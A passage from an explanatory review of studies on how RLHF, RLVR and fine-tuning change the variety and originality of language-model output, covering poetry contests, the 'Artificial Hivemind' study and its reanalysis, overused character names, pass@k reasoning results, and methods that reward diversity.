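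Success in these tests can be measured exactly, unlike success in writing stories. But no human opponent can read a model's probabilities, and a model that can run code can draw properly random numbers. The results are good evidence that post-training makes models more predictable, but only indirect evidence about creativity.

West and Potts tested this more directly with small poetry contests. The 70B base model, Llama Instruct and the finished Tülu 3 each wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics, including coffee and sleep. People compared random pairs of poems on originality, pleasantness or overall preference. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four topics, but never the one judged most pleasant. One of its coffee poems describes adenosine wrapped in caffeine dancing through the speaker's receptors, while one of Tülu's calls coffee "a soothing friend".

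People's preferences among poems were almost unrelated to originality (a rank correlation of −0.08) and moderately correlated with pleasantness (0.34). A reward model trained on choices like these would give poems higher scores for pleasantness but not for originality. RLHF could plausibly discourage originality in this way even if annotators don't particularly like familiar text.

The evidence is weak, however, because each poem took part in only about eight comparisons per contest, and people may call a poem original because it is odd. The base model's poems had the worst median rank for preference, but one of them won a preference contest outright. A poet willing to read many bad drafts might therefore do better with the base model.

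### Variety against quality

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, scored the same pair of models on both variety and quality. They gave the base and assistant versions of Llama 3 8B open-ended requests from real chatbot users, sampled ten answers to each, and counted how many differed in meaning. The base model averaged 8.13 different answers and the assistant 2.58. They scored quality with a public reward model from Skywork, and the base model's answers averaged 1.28 and the assistant's 7.62. They conclude that the base model is 3.15 times as diverse as the assistant and that the assistant's quality is 5.95 times as high.

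The second ratio means very little, because only the gaps between a reward model's scores matter. Adding ten to both averages would leave the gap unchanged but reduce the ratio from 5.95 to 1.56. The reward model also measures how well an answer would please annotators. Preference training aims for this, but it was almost unrelated to originality in the poetry contests. The first ratio may make the base model look better than it is, since ten different ways of failing to answer a request can count as ten different answers.

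The comparison still shows that base models are a poor substitute for assistants in most creative work, because much of their variety lies in answers that few people would want. But some of the variety that assistants lose could be kept without lowering quality. Wang and colleagues had the base model and the assistant write each answer together, with a simple rule for which one supplied each word. In one version of the method, the assistant supplies function words such as "and" and "if". For other words, the base model takes over when its most likely choice has a probability below a set threshold, because several continuations are then plausible. The best version of the method did 21.3% better on a joint measure of diversity and quality than the strongest earlier method that needed no retraining, and human ratings supported the result.

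### When many people use similar models

Trying another model helps a user who gets a dull answer only if that model answers differently. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times each, and compared the embeddings of the answers. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote the identical motto for a self-help page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise phone cases. Jiang and colleagues did not try to establish the cause, but list pretraining data and alignment among the possible causes.

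These similarities look less striking in a September 2026 reanalysis by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues point out that any two answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They found that even answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the convergence is real but much smaller than it first appeared.

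The original study also did not compare the models with people. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, and many people might choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

The share of answers that use the same idea is easier to interpret across many users than the similarity of embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues examined metaphors for time from 43 of the models in the original project. About 90% of the answers used a river, and the next most common image was a thief, at 4.5%. If two people each asked a randomly chosen model from this group, both would get a river about 81% of the time. But time is an extreme case, and was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested on newer models.

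Rewording the request affected the variety of ideas less than it affected the embeddings. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the embeddings became far more varied. Among answers that they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

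Jiang and colleagues also tested reward models, which bears more directly on RLHF. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, then compared the average ratings with the reward models' scores. The two correlated less well among answers that people had rated about equally. Jiang and colleagues infer that reward models favour one of several equally good answers, which would make the answers of a model trained on their scores less varied. But a correlation tends to fall when the ratings hardly differ, even if the reward model is accurate. Measuring how far apart the scores are for answers that people consider equally good would be more informative.

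All of this concerns what models write by themselves. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, measured how using a model affects the diversity of what people write. They hired 38 writers, who produced 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote three essays on different topics: one alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003. When working with a model, writers could press a key to see five possible continuations, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

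Essays written with the RLHF model made more similar points than essays written alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.166 instead of 0.154, a rise of about 8%. With GPT-3 it was 0.158, which did not differ significantly from writing alone. Writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from both models, so they relied on both about equally. The RLHF model's five suggestions were more like one another than GPT-3's were, and the points it contributed were more alike across essays. The writers' own contributions did not become more alike. Padmakumar and He find this somewhat reassuring but warn that repeated use might have other effects.

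The experiment comes closer than most to testing the complaint about creativity, but the effect is small and RLHF was not the only difference between the two models. It also measured how similar the essays were, not how good. A 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, which *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites, considered both. It found that AI assistance improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike, so the same help can benefit each writer and still leave readers with less variety.

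Readers can't tell from a single story whether a model overuses a name such as Elara. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write nearly 45,000 stories under several sets of instructions. With ordinary instructions, two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average, as if the model had only about 14 equally common names to choose from.

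Banning the most common names made the models overuse other names instead, and more than halved the share of names that real people have. A program that counted the names already used and chose among several sets the model proposed cut the 7.3% to 0.4%, while keeping the names nearly as natural as before. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also cite work that traced one model's repeated use of a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. At least some clichés therefore come from the examples developers train models on.

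### Creative reasoning

A hard mathematical problem has a right answer, but finding it may take an unusual idea. Researchers test how widely a model can search with pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem has a probability p of success, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, so the trained model is far more reliable on a single attempt, but average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50% because it can no longer solve the second problem.

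In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that RLVR has this effect. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics problems. The trained versions did better when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, a 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Tülu 3.1's results on competition mathematics followed the same pattern.

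With so many attempts, a model might reach some right answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. They also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one's answers, did extend what a model could solve.

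In theory, RLVR needn't lose any solutions. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and β is 0.5, the formula for the ideal trained model raises a 2% chance of success to 13%. The loss must come from how training works in practice. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identify one likely cause in GRPO, which learns from each attempt's

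advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + a small constant)

If every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem's rewards. With a 2% chance of success and eight attempts, this happens 85% of the time. Training on easier problems also makes the model's answers less varied, which can remove its rare solutions to hard problems.

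Cai and colleagues tried to prevent this in five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 256 attempts per problem to find the problems at the edge of its ability, then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them. Next, they ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They went through these steps three times. Their method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

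This is an encouraging result, but it doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, because they had already found that a teacher can introduce new solutions. Cai and colleagues also cite more direct responses, including some studies which found that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning when the measure takes account of the reasoning itself. Another found that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues limited their claim to the methods of the time, and suggested that training on a larger scale or through interaction with an environment might do better. Their results for models of up to 32 billion parameters are a poor guide to what the largest systems can now do.

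Solving a problem that mathematicians had left open is stronger evidence of creative reasoning than any competition score, because the system can't have memorised the solution. Such a success counts against the idea that post-training leaves models unable to produce anything new. But it doesn't show that reinforcement learning extended what the model can do unless the base model is also tested with the same tools and as many attempts. RLHF shouldn't be credited or blamed for the result either, since these systems go through several kinds of training. The same caution applies to the pass@k studies, whose rewards come from programs rather than human preferences.

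### Training for variety

Developers can also reward variety directly. According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, a method called Diverse Preference Optimization selects pairs of answers for rarity as well as quality, and another adds signals for novelty and surprise to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). A third method trains a model to avoid overused phrases, with about 90% effectiveness and less than 1% loss of quality.

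The formula for the ideal trained model shows what such a reward can and can't do. Suppose developers add a bonus of λ times the entropy of the model's answers, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. The solution becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+λ)) · exp(r(y)/(β+λ))

The power is now below 1, so the probabilities of equally rewarded answers become more even than in the starting model. With λ equal to β, three equally good jokes that began at 50%, 30% and 20% end at about 42%, 32% and 26%. A bonus of the right size would also cancel typicality bias. But the bonus weakens the effect of the reward. With β and λ both at 0.1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 150, instead of 22,000 without the bonus. The bonus protects bad answers as well as original ones, which is a reason to select for quality at the same time.

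Such rewards can have other side effects. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite research showing that common measures of diversity favour short texts, so a model trained to score well on them might simply write less. Wang and colleagues warn that changing a model's output probabilities through further training can weaken its safety and helpfulness.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, also from September 2026, instead aims for the amount of variety that people show. It measures how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, then divides the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio above 1 means too little variety, and a ratio below 1 means too much. For example, if people split evenly between two answers, their answers match 50% of the time. If a model splits 80 to 20, its answers match 68% of the time, and the ratio is 1.36.

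The researchers fine-tuned four small assistants on people's answers to three large surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and all four ended close to 1. The researchers then repeated the experiment with human solutions to programming problems, measuring how similar the programs were. The starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them towards 1. More examples brought the models closer to the human level, so their lack of variety isn't permanent.

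They also proved that the model's rate of coincidence can't differ from the target's by more than the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. This bound is useful for a survey question with a few possible answers. For a story, however, the divergence adds up over every token. An average of 0.01 per token over 500 tokens gives a total of 5, whose square root is above 2, while two rates of coincidence can never differ by more than 1. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about fiction unless the model fits its examples extremely closely.

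The experiments used SFT and did not test whether the variety would remain after later preference training. They also did not cover creative writing, where matching people would mean copying their clichés too. A model that learned metaphors for time this way would probably still compare time to a river, though perhaps no more often than people do.
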